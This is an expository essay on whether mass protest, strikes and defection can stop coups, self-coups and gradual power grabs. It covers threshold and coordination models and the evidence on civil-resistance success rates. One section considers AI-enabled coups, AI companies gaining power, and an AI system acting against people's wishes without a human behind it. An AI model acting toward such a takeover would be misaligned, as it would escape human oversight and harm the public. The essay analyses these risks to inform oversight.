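# Can popular mobilisation stop an authoritarian takeover, and what does the answer imply for human oversight of AI?

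## The question and the terms it uses

An authoritarian takeover is any seizure or entrenchment of power that removes others' lawful means of taking it back. Civilians have sometimes stopped one through mass mobilisation, meaning demonstrations, strikes and blockades by large numbers of people, but they have often failed. In Seoul in December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law with the backing of troops, but lawmakers met in emergency session and voted it down, and it lasted only about six hours (Khaleej Times, *South Korea cuts ex-president Yoon Suk Yeol's jail term for drone flights*, 2026). In Myanmar, the generals who seized power in February 2021 suppressed a massive nonviolent movement and were still ruling more than five years later (E-International Relations, *Myanmar’s Civil War and the Neo-Authoritarian Bloc*). Large crowds alone cannot explain the difference, since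 Myanmar had them. The question is what does explain it, and whether the same check on power would hold if artificial intelligence (AI) could do the work that rulers have so far needed many people to do.

### Three forms of takeover

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup as an illegal, overt attempt by soldiers or other state insiders to unseat the ruling executive. The definition is based on a comparison of fourteen earlier studies. It excludes mutinies over rations, because the soldiers are not trying to unseat the executive. It also excludes lawful pressure, such as when a general told Thailand's prime minister to resign during mass protests in 2008. Rebels, foreign armies and crowds do not count because they come from outside the state. Civilians in government can attempt a coup, as Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, did in 1962. He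 failed because he lacked military support.

A coup is the easiest kind of takeover for the public to recognise, because someone new claims to govern, often with soldiers in the street. It also leaves very little time to act. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful once the plotters have held power for seven days, a threshold they concede is somewhat arbitrary. By that rule, the 1991 coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev failed, because the plotters held power for only three days. The threshold does not mark the point when resistance becomes useless, but it gives a fair idea of how quickly a coup unfolds.

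Plotters have also learned to make a takeover harder to recognise by promising elections. Bermeo calls these promissory coups, and calculates in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) that their share of successful coups rose from 35 per cent before 1990 to 85 per cent afterwards. The promise gives citizens a reason to stay at home and wait for the elections. By Bermeo's dates, that wait lasted five months in Honduras and more than six years in Gambia, Pakistan and Fiji.

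A self-coup is an illegal move by a sitting leader against parliament, courts or elections to keep or extend power. President Alberto Fujimori of Peru carried one out in 1992. Khaleej Times reported that a South Korean court has given Yoon a life sentence, which he is appealing, for leading an insurrection with his decree. A self-coup is as sudden as a coup but harder to recognise as illegal, because the person giving the orders already has the right to give orders. A colonel who joins a coup knows that he is breaking with the government. In a self-coup he can take part just by obeying his superiors, and he must be sure of the law if he refuses. However, the parliament or court under attack still exists and can contradict the leader in public, as lawmakers in Seoul did after pushing past armed soldiers and police, according to KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime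 minister for his role*.

Specialists disagree about what counts as a self-coup. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) lists 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, and separately lists 90 incidents that did not fully meet its criteria. Powell and Thyne exclude self-coups from their data, so their figures on how often coups fail are not direct evidence about events like the one in Seoul.

A gradual power grab is the step-by-step weakening of checks by an elected leader, mostly by formally legal means. Many writers call this democratic backsliding. Bermeo uses that phrase more broadly and calls this form executive aggrandizement. Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan is one of her main examples. Voters approved some two dozen constitutional changes in a 2010 referendum, and the president gained the power to name fourteen of the seventeen judges of the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave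 the justice minister control over the body that disciplines judges, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts. No single step was an obvious occasion for a general strike. The mass protests of 2013 started over plans to build on Gezi Park in Istanbul.

Bermeo argued that slow slides of this kind often lack the "bright spark" that sets off an effective call to action. New rules on electoral districts or voter registration look too technical to draw a mass protest. When judges and journalists object, their opponents can dismiss them as people defending their own privileges. The leader also tends to have majority support, or to be gaining it, which is how the laws pass. Even in hindsight, it is uncertain when these slides began. The dataset in *Incumbent takeovers*, which covers 495 cases of leaders expanding their own power between 1918 and 2019, gives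 only estimates of the starting years.

While some real electoral competition survives, voters can still take power back, and a movement may have years to organise. But the leader can use the same years to weaken the courts, newspapers and associations that a movement would need.

### Why rulers need cooperation

Hope in mass resistance rests on the old observation that no ruler governs alone. In the mid-sixteenth century, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* that a tyrant has only the strength his subjects lend him and would fall if they simply stopped serving. He also noticed that this support is hierarchical, with five or six people who have the tyrant's ear, several hundred who profit under them, several thousand under those, and so on until a good part of the country has a stake in the arrangement.

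Mohandas Gandhi made a method of noncooperation, which means withholding the work, obedience or recognition that a ruler needs. He wrote in 1909 that the British held India because Indians let them, and in the campaign of 1920–22 he asked Indians to give up British titles and stay away from British courts, schools and elections. He called the campaign off after protesters killed a group of policemen, and India did not become independent for another twenty-five years.

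Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, presented the method as a strategy that did not require Gandhi's religious commitments. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), he argued that political power depends on sources such as skilled labour, administrative knowledge, material resources and the habit of obedience, all of which people can withhold. He later proposed that whole countries train for noncooperation in advance, as a defence against invaders and usurpers at home. By his own account, no country had yet fought that way, and the only historical precedents were improvised. Most of what scholars know about resistance to takeovers therefore comes from cases in which people had not prepared for it.

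Writers in Sharp's tradition call the organisations that keep a ruler in power the "pillars of support". These are the army and police, the civil service, business, the media and the clergy. A protest threatens a ruler mainly through its effect on these organisations, since even a million people in a square take little from the ruler directly. The ruler is in trouble if the tax office stops collecting, dockers and bank clerks stay at home, or soldiers refuse to shoot. Defection means refusal by soldiers, police, officials or party allies to carry out a ruler's orders. It includes deliberate slowness, which is harder to detect and therefore to punish.

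The idea that rulers depend on cooperation can become circular when stated as a law of politics. If a ruler's fall is the only proof that cooperation was lost, no case could ever count against the idea. It becomes testable when someone specifies beforehand which people a ruler needs and how many of them must refuse. Rulers commonly depend on their own population, but the degree varies a good deal, and outside help can reduce it. An army that wants only an outpost on a remote coast may need nothing from the inhabitants. Myanmar's generals kept going with help from Russia and, more cautiously, China, according to an account published by E-International Relations.

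### What success can mean

People who disagree about whether popular resistance works often count different outcomes as success. The narrowest is stopping the attempt, which means that the plotters or the leader give up before they have consolidated power. A second is removing the ruler, which is the usual aim when the takeover happened long ago. A third is restoring the old order, which means that the former constitution and its officeholders return. The most demanding is a lasting democracy, which a country may never have had before.

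These do not always happen together. In South Korea, stopping the decree took a night, but removing the president took until the following April. The Soviet coup of 1991 failed within days and Gorbachev returned to office, but the Soviet Union dissolved before the year ended. Haiti's elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, returned to office in 1994, three years after a coup, but only as part of an international intervention. Bermeo followed five countries in which opponents of a promissory coup won the elections that followed (Lesotho, Niger, Pakistan, Thailand and Guinea-Bissau) and found a substantial improvement in political and civil rights only in Lesotho. In Thailand, the army let the winners govern for a while, then seized power again in 2014, this time without promising elections.

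Crowds also do not always defend the constitution. Bermeo pointed out that large numbers of Thais supported the unlawful removal of an elected government. In Egypt in 2013, vast demonstrations demanded the departure of an elected president, and the army removed him. A researcher who scored every fall of a ruler after mass protest as a success would have to count that coup as a victory for popular resistance. For the problem of takeover, the closest measure of success is whether the attempt was stopped. The available statistics do not fit this measure well, because the best-known studies of protest campaigns mostly concern the removal of rulers and occupiers already in place.

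### The question about AI

All of this assumes that holding power requires the cooperation of many people. Advanced AI makes that assumption doubtful, though how doubtful depends on who or what holds the power.

A ruler who uses AI is closest to the historical cases. An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by a person or small group that relies on advanced AI in place of human supporters. If software can monitor a population, process a state's paperwork or direct armed drones, clerks and conscripts have less leverage when they refuse to cooperate. Whether mobilisation can work depends on how many people the ruler still needs and whether those people know they are needed.

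The pillars are different for a company that controls AI. It has no army, and it depends on engineers, customers, investors, suppliers of chips and electricity, and governments that regulate it or buy from it. A march through the capital may not sway most of these groups, but a few hundred engineers refusing to cooperate might. The company's power could also grow in a way that resembles a gradual power grab, since each product and contract may be lawful on its own and there may be no single day that looks like a takeover.

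The case least like the historical ones is an AI system that acts against people's wishes with no human usurper behind it. Such a system would presumably need electricity, data centres and, at least for now, people willing to keep them running, so people would have something to withhold. But resistance has worked on human opponents partly through fear, shame and divided loyalties, and we cannot assume that an AI system has any equivalent. People would also have to notice what was happening. Human oversight is the ability of people to see what an AI system does and to correct or stop it. Public oversight is that ability exercised by the population at large, directly or through elections, law, the press and protest.

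### What the evidence can show

Formal theory explains why people who all want to resist may still stay at home. Each will go out only if confident that the others will. Resistance therefore depends largely on common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on. A mathematical model can establish what follows from its assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold during actual takeovers.

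Statistical frequencies depend heavily on definitions. Powell and Thyne checked 1,259 alleged coups from earlier datasets and rejected nearly two thirds, either because they could find no trace of them or because earlier scholars had counted rumours, rebellions or popular protests as coups. The figures may understate what mobilisation achieves, because no dataset can include coups that officers never attempted because they expected the country to refuse to obey. They may also overstate it if people turn out in large numbers mainly when a regime is already weakening.

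Experiments and surveys come closer to showing cause and effect. A researcher can vary one detail of a scenario and see whether soldiers become less willing to fire or voters less willing to forgive, but respondents risk nothing by answering. Case histories describe people who faced real danger, and they can establish the order of events, such as whether the troops wavered before or after the crowds arrived. However, historians write most about the dramatic cases, which skews the selection. Scholars also disagree about what happened in the same cases, with one crediting street protests and another a quarrel among generals. These disputes help show which claims hold up under criticism.

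The evidence about AI is thinner and of a different kind. No AI-enabled coup is on record, so conclusions about a ruler who uses AI have to come from reasoning about which human tasks a takeover requires and which of them machines can perform. There is a short record of public pressure on AI companies. For AI systems that act on their own, researchers have tests and incident reports, which are mainly evidence about whether people can see and stop what a system does. Whether a whole population could do so is a separate question, and the history of coups provides evidence on it only by analogy.

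## Theory: how unarmed people can defeat an armed takeover

Rulers depend on the cooperation of many people, but anyone who withholds it alone risks prison or death and changes nothing. Theorists therefore treat resistance as a coordination problem, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. Civilians and the soldiers sent to control them each face such a problem.

### Thresholds

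The simplest model of how a crowd forms comes from the American sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. His main example was a riot, but he meant the model to cover strikes, voting and any other choice between two options whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many others choose the same way. Joining a riot becomes safer as it grows, because each rioter is less likely to be arrested. A person's threshold is the share of the group he must see join before he will. An instigator has a threshold of zero, and someone who would never join has a threshold of 100 per cent. Thresholds depend on how much people risk by joining as well as how strongly they support the cause, so Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it.

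Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, where a person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The instigator, whose threshold is 0, breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, nobody joins the instigator. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

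To generalise, let F(x) be the share of the crowd with thresholds at or below x, and r(t) the share that has joined by time t. Everyone whose threshold is at or below r(t) will have joined by the next step, so r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the crowd stops growing at the first level where F(r) = r. In the altered square, growth stops as soon as one per cent have joined, because only one per cent have thresholds that low.

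More realistic crowds can be just as sensitive. Granovetter also tried a bell-shaped distribution of thresholds with an average of 25 and varied only their spread. As the standard deviation rises towards 12.2, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six. Just past 12.2, it jumps to nearly 100. The outcome also depends on who happens to turn up. Suppose that each threshold from 0 to 99 is held by one per cent of a city, and that crowds of 100 gather at random. A crowd has a 37 per cent chance of containing no instigator, and a further 14 per cent chance of containing exactly one instigator and nobody with threshold 1 to follow. In over half of such crowds, then, at most one person acts. An analyst therefore could not predict whether a given crowd would rise, even from exact knowledge of the city's average opinion.

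Some of this fragility comes from assuming that people always follow their thresholds. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated crowds with Granovetter's bell-shaped distribution of thresholds at its critical point, but let people sometimes join too early or drop out, with an average error rate of 3 per cent. Without errors, nearly everyone joined in a quarter of the crowds, and the rest failed. With errors, crowds of 100 reached full participation within 25 rounds and crowds of 1,000 within ten, because someone eventually joined early by accident and kept the cascade going. Crowds of ten stayed unpredictable. Errors also started some cascades in crowds that had too few instigators.

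This is encouraging for large populations with a strong shared interest in resisting. But the simulated people have many rounds in which to start or stop resisting, with no lasting penalty. Under martial law, someone who resists too early may be jailed before they can try again.

### Hidden preferences

In Granovetter's basic model, people can see who has joined. Under a repressive government, they also have to guess what others think, because many people hide their opinions. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) called this hiding preference falsification. A person's private preference is what they would express in a secret ballot, and their public preference is what they let others see.

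In Kuran's model, each person publicly backs either the government or the opposition, based on reputation and integrity. Each side rewards its supporters' reputations, and does so more as its share of public support grows. Integrity matters because pretending is uncomfortable. Let S be the share of public support that he expects the opposition to have, and let x be his private preference, from 0 (entirely for the government) to 1 (entirely for the opposition). Backing the government is worth g(1 − S) + N(1 − x) to him, and backing the opposition is worth h(S) + N(x), where g and h are the reputational rewards from the government and the opposition, and N is the value of honesty. He switches to the opposition when the second sum exceeds the first. The value of S at which this happens is his threshold, and it is lower the more he privately dislikes the government. The model leaves out the benefits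 of living under a better government, because one person's choice hardly affects whether he gets it.

Private opinion can therefore change a lot before anyone notices. Suppose a bad winter lowers one person's threshold in the altered square from 2 to 1. He behaves as before, so neither his neighbours nor the secret police detect a change. The next time someone breaks a window, all 100 join.

Kuran collected evidence that even people with the best information and the most to lose have failed to see revolutions coming. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, the CIA judged in a study that his position was very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. That December, Khomeini's aides were still looking for somewhere he could live once his permission to stay in France ran out.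 In Switzerland in early 1917, Lenin predicted that his own generation would not live to see the great upheaval in Russia. Three days before the Tsar fell, the British ambassador reported some disorders but "nothing serious".

*Now out of Never* (Kuran, 1991) extended the argument to the collapse of communist rule in eastern Europe in 1989. Kuran argued that people who hid their dislike of their governments misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising. Susanne Lohmann records that East Germans demonstrated on thirteen consecutive Mondays from 25 September. Turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November, a few days before the Berlin Wall fell. Holding the protests on a regular day helped because people who were still hesitating could judge the next Monday's risk from the last Monday's turnout.

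The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp objected that surveys of the protesters reveal more about their attitudes than Lohmann's formal model does. He argued, based on surveys from 1990, that the protesters had overestimated their chance of changing the regime. This is consistent with the threshold models, in which people act on what they expect of others, rightly or wrongly. It also suggests that people can keep protesting because they are too hopeful, when an accurate forecast would have stopped them. However, the protesters answered these surveys after the regime had given way, and people who know how something ended tend to remember having expected it.

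### Common knowledge

People may fail to act together even when each privately knows what the others think. Suppose two clerks in a ministry, Ana and Ben, would each refuse to process the plotters' decrees, but only if the other refused too. A friend tells each of them separately that the other hates the coup. Ana now knows what Ben thinks, but she does not know whether he has heard about her. If he has not, he will probably obey out of caution, so she obeys as well. Ben reasons the same way. If the friend had told them both in the same room, each would have seen the other listening, and their willingness to refuse would have become common knowledge.

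Common knowledge can take the place of an instigator. Macy and Evtushenko describe a group in which everyone has a threshold of one, meaning that each person will act only after someone else has. Nobody starts, even though they are all far more willing to act than the average person in Granovetter's square, where the mean threshold is 49.5. If they all knew each other's thresholds, and knew that the others knew them, they could act together. They could also all stay at home, since nobody wants to act alone, so they still need a signal for when to move. A call for a general strike on a named day can provide one, as can a televised appeal by a deposed president. Private conversations might spread the same opinion without people learning when it was safe to act on it.

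Kuran and Romero's (2019) research review, *The Logic of Revolutions*, concludes that social media make it easier to mobilise people and speed up the flow of information through existing networks, but that using them this way becomes riskier for individuals as governments learn to monitor the internet. The altered square shows why monitoring could be so effective. If a government can identify the few people with very low thresholds, it may be able to stop a hundred people from joining by arresting only the one who would have gone second.

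### Agreeing on what counts as a violation

People who are ready to resist a violation of their rights may still disagree about whether one has occurred. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, the political scientist Barry Weingast (1997) treats the policing of rulers as a coordination problem among citizens whose situations differ. He argues that limits on a ruler last only if they are self-enforcing, meaning that the ruler finds it in his own interest to respect them. Respecting them is in his interest if he expects citizens to act together against him when he oversteps, and they can do that only if they agree on what counts as a violation.

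A ruler can defeat this check by harming one group at a time. Suppose he falls if both the farmers and the townspeople resist, but survives if only one group does. Robbery takes 3 from a group, and resisting takes 1 whether or not it works. If he robs both groups at once, each will give up 1 to save 3, provided it expects the other to resist too. If he robs only the farmers, the townspeople would lose 1 by helping and save nothing, so they don't help. The farmers can expect to lose 3 if they submit and 4 if they resist alone, so they submit. The following year he robs the townspeople, and now the farmers have no reason to help. Both groups end up losing 3, although if they had defended each other, each would have lost at most 2, and nothing if the ruler had expected it and left them alone.

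Townspeople who expect the ruler to target them later have a reason to help the farmers now, but only if they trust the farmers to help them in return. The ruler can easily undermine that trust by giving the townspeople a share of what he takes. The groups can protect it by agreeing beforehand on a list of acts that oblige everybody to respond, whoever the victim is. A constitution or a pact between rival elites can provide such a list.

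Weingast applied the framework to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. In the early 1680s, the crown had driven Whigs out of local office with Tory approval. When James II later turned on the Tories and their church, leading men of both parties invited William of Orange to intervene, and the Declaration of Rights afterwards listed royal acts that Parliament would no longer accept. The case illustrates how a ruler can unite his opponents by attacking the second group too soon, but it is little evidence about unarmed resistance because William brought an army.

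The model also helps explain why gradual power grabs are harder to resist than coups. An officer who dissolves parliament and suspends the constitution wrongs nearly everyone at once. When Erdoğan's government removed judges, it immediately harmed only a small group, and most other Turks were in the position of the townspeople.

### The soldier's choice

Civilians who coordinate still face armed men. In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh, a political scientist who interviewed participants in Ghana's coups, argued that soldiers also have a coordination problem. Most soldiers want above all to avoid both fighting one another and ending up on the losing side, so each unit tries to guess what the others will do. Plotters win by making their success look certain, even if few officers support them and their own force is small. Singh therefore rejected the views that a coup is a battle, which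 the stronger side wins, or a kind of election, which the more popular side wins. Plotters try to seize the radio or television station because a broadcast reaches all the units at once, and every commander who hears it can assume that the others have heard it too.

The choice of a single unit can be worked out with invented payoffs.

| | Takeover succeeds | Takeover fails |
|---|---|---|
| Unit obeys the plotters | +1 | −3 |
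| Unit refuses | −1 | 0 |

Let p be the unit's estimate of the chance that the takeover will succeed. Obeying is worth p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 on average, and refusing is worth −p. The unit obeys if 4p − 3 > −p, which means p > 0.6. Its opinion of the plotters matters only if it affects the payoffs.

If a crowd blocks the road, the unit can obey only by forcing its way through or shooting people who might be its neighbours. This lowers the value of obeying by 1, to 4p − 4, whether or not the takeover succeeds. The unit now obeys only if it thinks the chance of success is above 0.8. A unit that puts the chance at 0.7 would therefore refuse, though it would have obeyed if the road had been empty.

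That added deterrent accomplishes nothing if the plotters have already persuaded the unit that their chance of success is 0.9. The crowd would also have to lower that estimate, and it can, because the commander knows that other units are meeting crowds and facing the same choice. If one unit refuses and the others hear of it, they have reason to think the coup less likely to succeed, and more of them may refuse. A parliament's public vote against a self-coup, like the one in Seoul, can have a similar effect, because every commander can assume that the others know about it. On Singh's account, resistance should do the most good in the first hours, while soldiers are still guessing whether the coup will succeed. A crowd of the same size a week later may face units that have all made up their minds.

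The arithmetic also suggests why it matters how a crowd treats soldiers. If the crowd is so hostile that a soldier who lays down his rifle suffers as much as one who advances, the loss of 1 applies to both choices, and the threshold falls back to 0.6, its level when the street is empty. To change a soldier's decision, a crowd has to make obeying worse than refusing, for instance by blocking the road while welcoming soldiers who change sides.

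Leniency from the government can backfire. If soldiers expect forgiveness after a failed takeover, so that the penalty for having obeyed is only 1 instead of 3, the threshold falls to one third and the plot becomes much less risky. An amnesty limited to soldiers who abandon the plot before a deadline avoids most of this problem, because they must defect to receive it. The payoffs in these examples are made up, and only studies of real soldiers can show how often they refuse.

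### The ruler's dilemma

A ruler who survives the first days needs a force that can put down protests. A force strong enough to control the whole population is also strong enough to remove him, but one he keeps weak may fail to stop large protests.

Rulers try to escape this by dividing their forces. Saddam Hussein kept a Republican Guard alongside Iraq's regular army, and a Special Republican Guard to protect him in Baghdad from both. Others promote relatives or station the best troops far from the capital. These measures make it harder for officers to organise a coup, but they can also hinder repression, because units that distrust one another cooperate badly.

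Mass protest makes the dilemma worse. To clear the streets, the ruler has to bring armed troops into the capital, where they are most dangerous to him, and their commanders learn that he cannot do without them. A movement can therefore bring down a ruler without winning a single clash. According to Kuran, observers in early 1917 widely believed that the army was loyal to the Tsar and that revolution was impossible without its cooperation. But the troops ordered to fire on the crowds in Petrograd mutinied instead, and Nicholas II abdicated within days.

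The dilemma gives civilians some leverage, but the outcome depends on what soldiers decide to do. Officers who remove a ruler must then face the crowd that was protesting against him. If they expect the crowd to turn on them next, they may judge it safer to stand by him. If they expect it to support them, they may take power for themselves, as the Egyptian army did in 2013. A ruler with a force of machines that obeyed only him would not face the dilemma.

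### How much the models can predict

The models show how an uprising could succeed, but not that any particular uprising succeeded for those reasons. They also fit too many outcomes after the fact. If an uprising spreads, we can say the thresholds formed an unbroken chain, and if it fizzles out, we can say there was a gap. Kuran made a similar criticism of rival theories, and it applies to his own as well. He observed that a revolution brings so many hidden conflicts into the open that a writer with a little imagination can explain it by almost any social theory.

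Granovetter said his model would be useless if most people's thresholds were either 0 or 100 per cent, because their behaviour would then not depend on other people's. The model also assumes that each person has only one tipping point, and he conceded that some people might have more. A cautious person could join a riot when half the crowd had joined and leave when nine tenths had, for fear that so large a riot would bring reprisals. Others may stay at home because they expect a good turnout without them, as some students did in a field experiment in Hong Kong.

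Measurement is the bigger obstacle, because a person's threshold becomes visible only when they act. Granovetter described a 1977 dissertation in which David Dozier tried to get around this by studying the spread of family planning through 23 Korean villages. Dozier used 18 villages to work out how women's characteristics related to their thresholds, then used the results to predict what happened in the other five. When the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the model predicted worse than standard methods. Above that level it did far better, and many of its predictions were nearly perfect. But some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the events they were meant to predict. The women also had no reason to hide their intentions from the secret police, as potential protesters might.

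Tests of Kuran's theory face that last difficulty. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) reports experiments designed to test the theory on computer-simulated agents. Such experiments can show whether rare, sudden cascades follow from Kuran's assumptions, but not whether those assumptions were true of East Germans in 1989.

The models also omit important causes that precede the cascade. Granovetter took people's preferences as given and left it to others to explain where they came from. Beissinger (2023), in *The Evolving Study of Revolution*, argues that much of the current literature concentrates on the process of contention, and calls for more attention to history and underlying structural factors. For example, a lost war or an unpaid army may lower thousands of people's thresholds at once, which a study of the cascade alone would miss.

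In 1991, Kuran did make one forecast, that revolutions would keep surprising the world. He later counted the Arab Spring among those surprises in an interview with Persuasion. The forecast has held up, but it doesn't help anyone predict which government will fall next.

Defenders of the models can better reply that the models predict what rulers attack first. If resistance depends on people learning what others think and agreeing on what has happened, a usurper should attack communication and the shared account of events before dealing with most of his individual opponents. Myanmar's generals cut phone and internet connections on the morning of their coup. Yoon's martial-law decree banned political gatherings and put the media under military control. Plotters who promise elections or claim to be defending the constitution are attacking the shared account of events, since citizens who cannot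 agree that a takeover has occurred will not resist it together.

This evidence is suggestive, but a ruler might also shut down newspapers simply because he dislikes criticism. Efforts to stop people from learning how many others agree with them are stronger evidence. Communist Czechoslovakia's government polled its citizens and circulated the results in an official bulletin. Kuran notes in *Now out of Never* that every issue carried a reminder to researchers that it was not for the public, "not even for your friends and acquaintances". Revolutionary governments also regularly turn on dissenters, including people who risked their lives for the revolution. Kuran suggests that the new leaders remember how quickly support for the old regime collapsed, and fear that any opposition they tolerate could spread just as fast.

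## Statistics on resistance campaigns and the 3.5% rule

Threshold models show how an uprising could spread, but measuring how often uprisings succeed requires a list that includes the failures. The American political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compiled the best-known list. They met in 2006 at a workshop on civil resistance, or organised nonviolent struggle. The readings cited cases such as Serbia, Poland and the Philippines as evidence that unarmed movements could do better than armed ones. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), Chenoweth suspected that these cases were outliers, since governments had crushed peaceful movements in Burma in 1988 and at Tiananmen Square in 1989. Stephan challenged Chenoweth to design a study that would settle the question.

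### What the dataset counts

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Stephan and Chenoweth compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006. They defined a campaign as a series of observable, continuous tactics in pursuit of a political objective, with a discernible leadership, which ruled out spontaneous riots. According to Harvard Magazine, a campaign also needed at least 1,000 participants. Nearly all the campaigns aimed to bring down a regime, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory, aims that later work calls "maximalist". The American civil rights movement is not included because its goal was reform.

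The researchers used different methods to find violent and nonviolent campaigns. For the nonviolent ones, they searched the literature on civil resistance, checked each case against other sources, and asked experts what they had missed. For the violent ones, they relied mainly on an existing list of wars that had each caused at least 1,000 battle deaths. Both methods miss movements that governments crushed early, and nobody knows which method misses more.

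Stephan and Chenoweth counted a campaign as nonviolent if it relied wholly or mainly on unarmed methods, and as violent if it committed a significant amount of violence. They conceded that a single label simplifies movements that did both, such as the African National Congress in South Africa. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. In later versions of the data, it must achieve its aim within one year of its peak. By that rule India's independence movement was only a partial success, because the British took longer than a year to leave.

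Stephan and Chenoweth found that 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth extended the count to 628 campaigns up to 2019, and the gap hardly changed. The outcomes of the 565 that had ended were as follows:

| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 26% |
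| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |

### Why nonviolent campaigns might win more often

Chenoweth and Stephan's main explanation is the size and diversity of participation. Joining a strike takes less physical strength, training and secrecy than joining a guerrilla band, and fewer people have moral objections to it. Nonviolent campaigns therefore attract more people from more parts of society, including some with relatives or colleagues inside the regime. A movement that includes bank clerks and dockers can also disrupt more of what a ruler depends on than a movement of students alone.

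Stephan and Chenoweth offered two further explanations. Violence against unarmed people is harder to justify, so it is more likely to backfire by angering the public and the regime's own supporters. Officials may also find it easier to bargain with opponents who have not tried to kill them. When regimes cracked down violently, the nonviolent campaigns were more than six times as likely as the violent ones to succeed fully.

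They expected nonviolent methods to make defections by soldiers and police more likely, but found no significant effect. They suggested that their measure missed defections by civil servants because it covered only large-scale breakdowns in the security forces. Chenoweth still regards defection as the main reason a campaign's size matters, and said in an interview published by Harvard's Belfer Center that numbers matter "because they can provoke these shifts in loyalty".

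### How firm the comparison is

The article warned that the data might overrepresent successful campaigns. A peaceful movement that the police break up in its first week is much less likely to be recorded than one that topples a government. The political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq tested this in 2015 by looking for Latin American campaigns that the dataset had missed. He found thirteen, of which eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those eleven had succeeded. Chenoweth replied that the first version of the dataset had missed some cases, but that Lehoucq may have used different rules for what to include.

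If 53 of 100 recorded nonviolent campaigns succeeded, another 104 unrecorded failures would lower their success rate to 26 per cent and close the gap with violent campaigns. The dataset would have to omit about one nonviolent failure for every nonviolent campaign it contains, and more if it also omits violent failures. That is a lot, but it is possible for the early twentieth century, when few foreign reporters covered strikes in small countries.

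A harder problem is that movements choose their methods partly according to their prospects. A commenter on *Civil resistance and the 3.5% rule*, an online forum post, illustrated this with an imaginary world in which causes' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. Those with less than a 10 per cent chance turn to violence, which triples their chances. Nonviolent campaigns then succeed 55 per cent of the time and violent ones only 15 per cent, although violence helped every group that used it. Some evidence suggests that movements with poor prospects do turn to violence. Carrington (2013) found that divided societies tend to have armed rebellions rather than civil resistance, and a movement confined to one ethnic group may struggle to win over soldiers from another.

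Researchers try to adjust for such differences statistically. In *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, Dworschak (2023) re-ran the eight main regressions from Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book, which has the same title as their article. The estimates matched the book's, but in three regressions the advantage of nonviolence was not statistically significant, even though the book's table marked it as highly significant. According to a footnote in the book, these marks referred to the joint significance of nonviolence and the number of participants.

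Dworschak concentrated on the most comprehensive model that still favoured nonviolence. Its estimate implies that nonviolent campaigns have 2.6 times the odds of success of violent ones. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from just under 1 to about 7, where 1 means no advantage. The model covers only 134 campaigns, because the others lacked some of the necessary information. Dworschak added simulated nonviolent failures to the data, based on real failures that the model had left out. Adding one was usually enough to make the result no longer significant, even at the lenient 10 per cent level.

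This test is partly unfair to the theory, as Dworschak recognised. The model compares campaigns with the same number of participants, but if nonviolence works by attracting more people, that comparison removes much of its advantage. When Dworschak left out the number of participants, the result was less sensitive to missing campaigns, but still sensitive to unmeasured factors. The three models that used all 323 campaigns also showed a significant advantage for nonviolence.

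In the working paper *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) argue that the book misreported some results in ways that favoured civil resistance, and that the cross-national data give no clear basis for believing that nonviolence is substantially more effective. They add that this is not evidence that nonviolence backfires. Stockholm University's *Nonviolent Movements Not Only Win — They Win Faster* (2026) announced a study led by Ilker Kalin, which found that nonviolent movements also tend to succeed sooner. But this finding does not resolve the selection problem, because movements with weaker opponents would win both more often and sooner.

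The evidence therefore does not establish that choosing nonviolence doubles a movement's chances of success. But the critics have not shown that armed struggle works better, and large unarmed movements have brought down many governments that had armies.

### The 3.5% rule

The political scientist Mark Lichbach suggested in 1995 that 5 per cent of a population could bring down a government. Chenoweth checked this idea against the dataset and said in a 2013 talk that no campaign had failed once 3.5 per cent of the population took part in a peak event. The claim spread widely in that form. Robson (2019), in *The '3.5% rule'*, told BBC readers that protests of this size had "never failed to bring about change".

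The 3.5 per cent figure measures attendance at a campaign's largest event, usually a demonstration. The Commons Library, an online collection for activists, explains that the figure is not a total of everyone who took part during the campaign. It also excludes sympathisers who stayed at home, and they usually far outnumber the people in the street. In the United States, 3.5 per cent of the population is nearly 12 million people.

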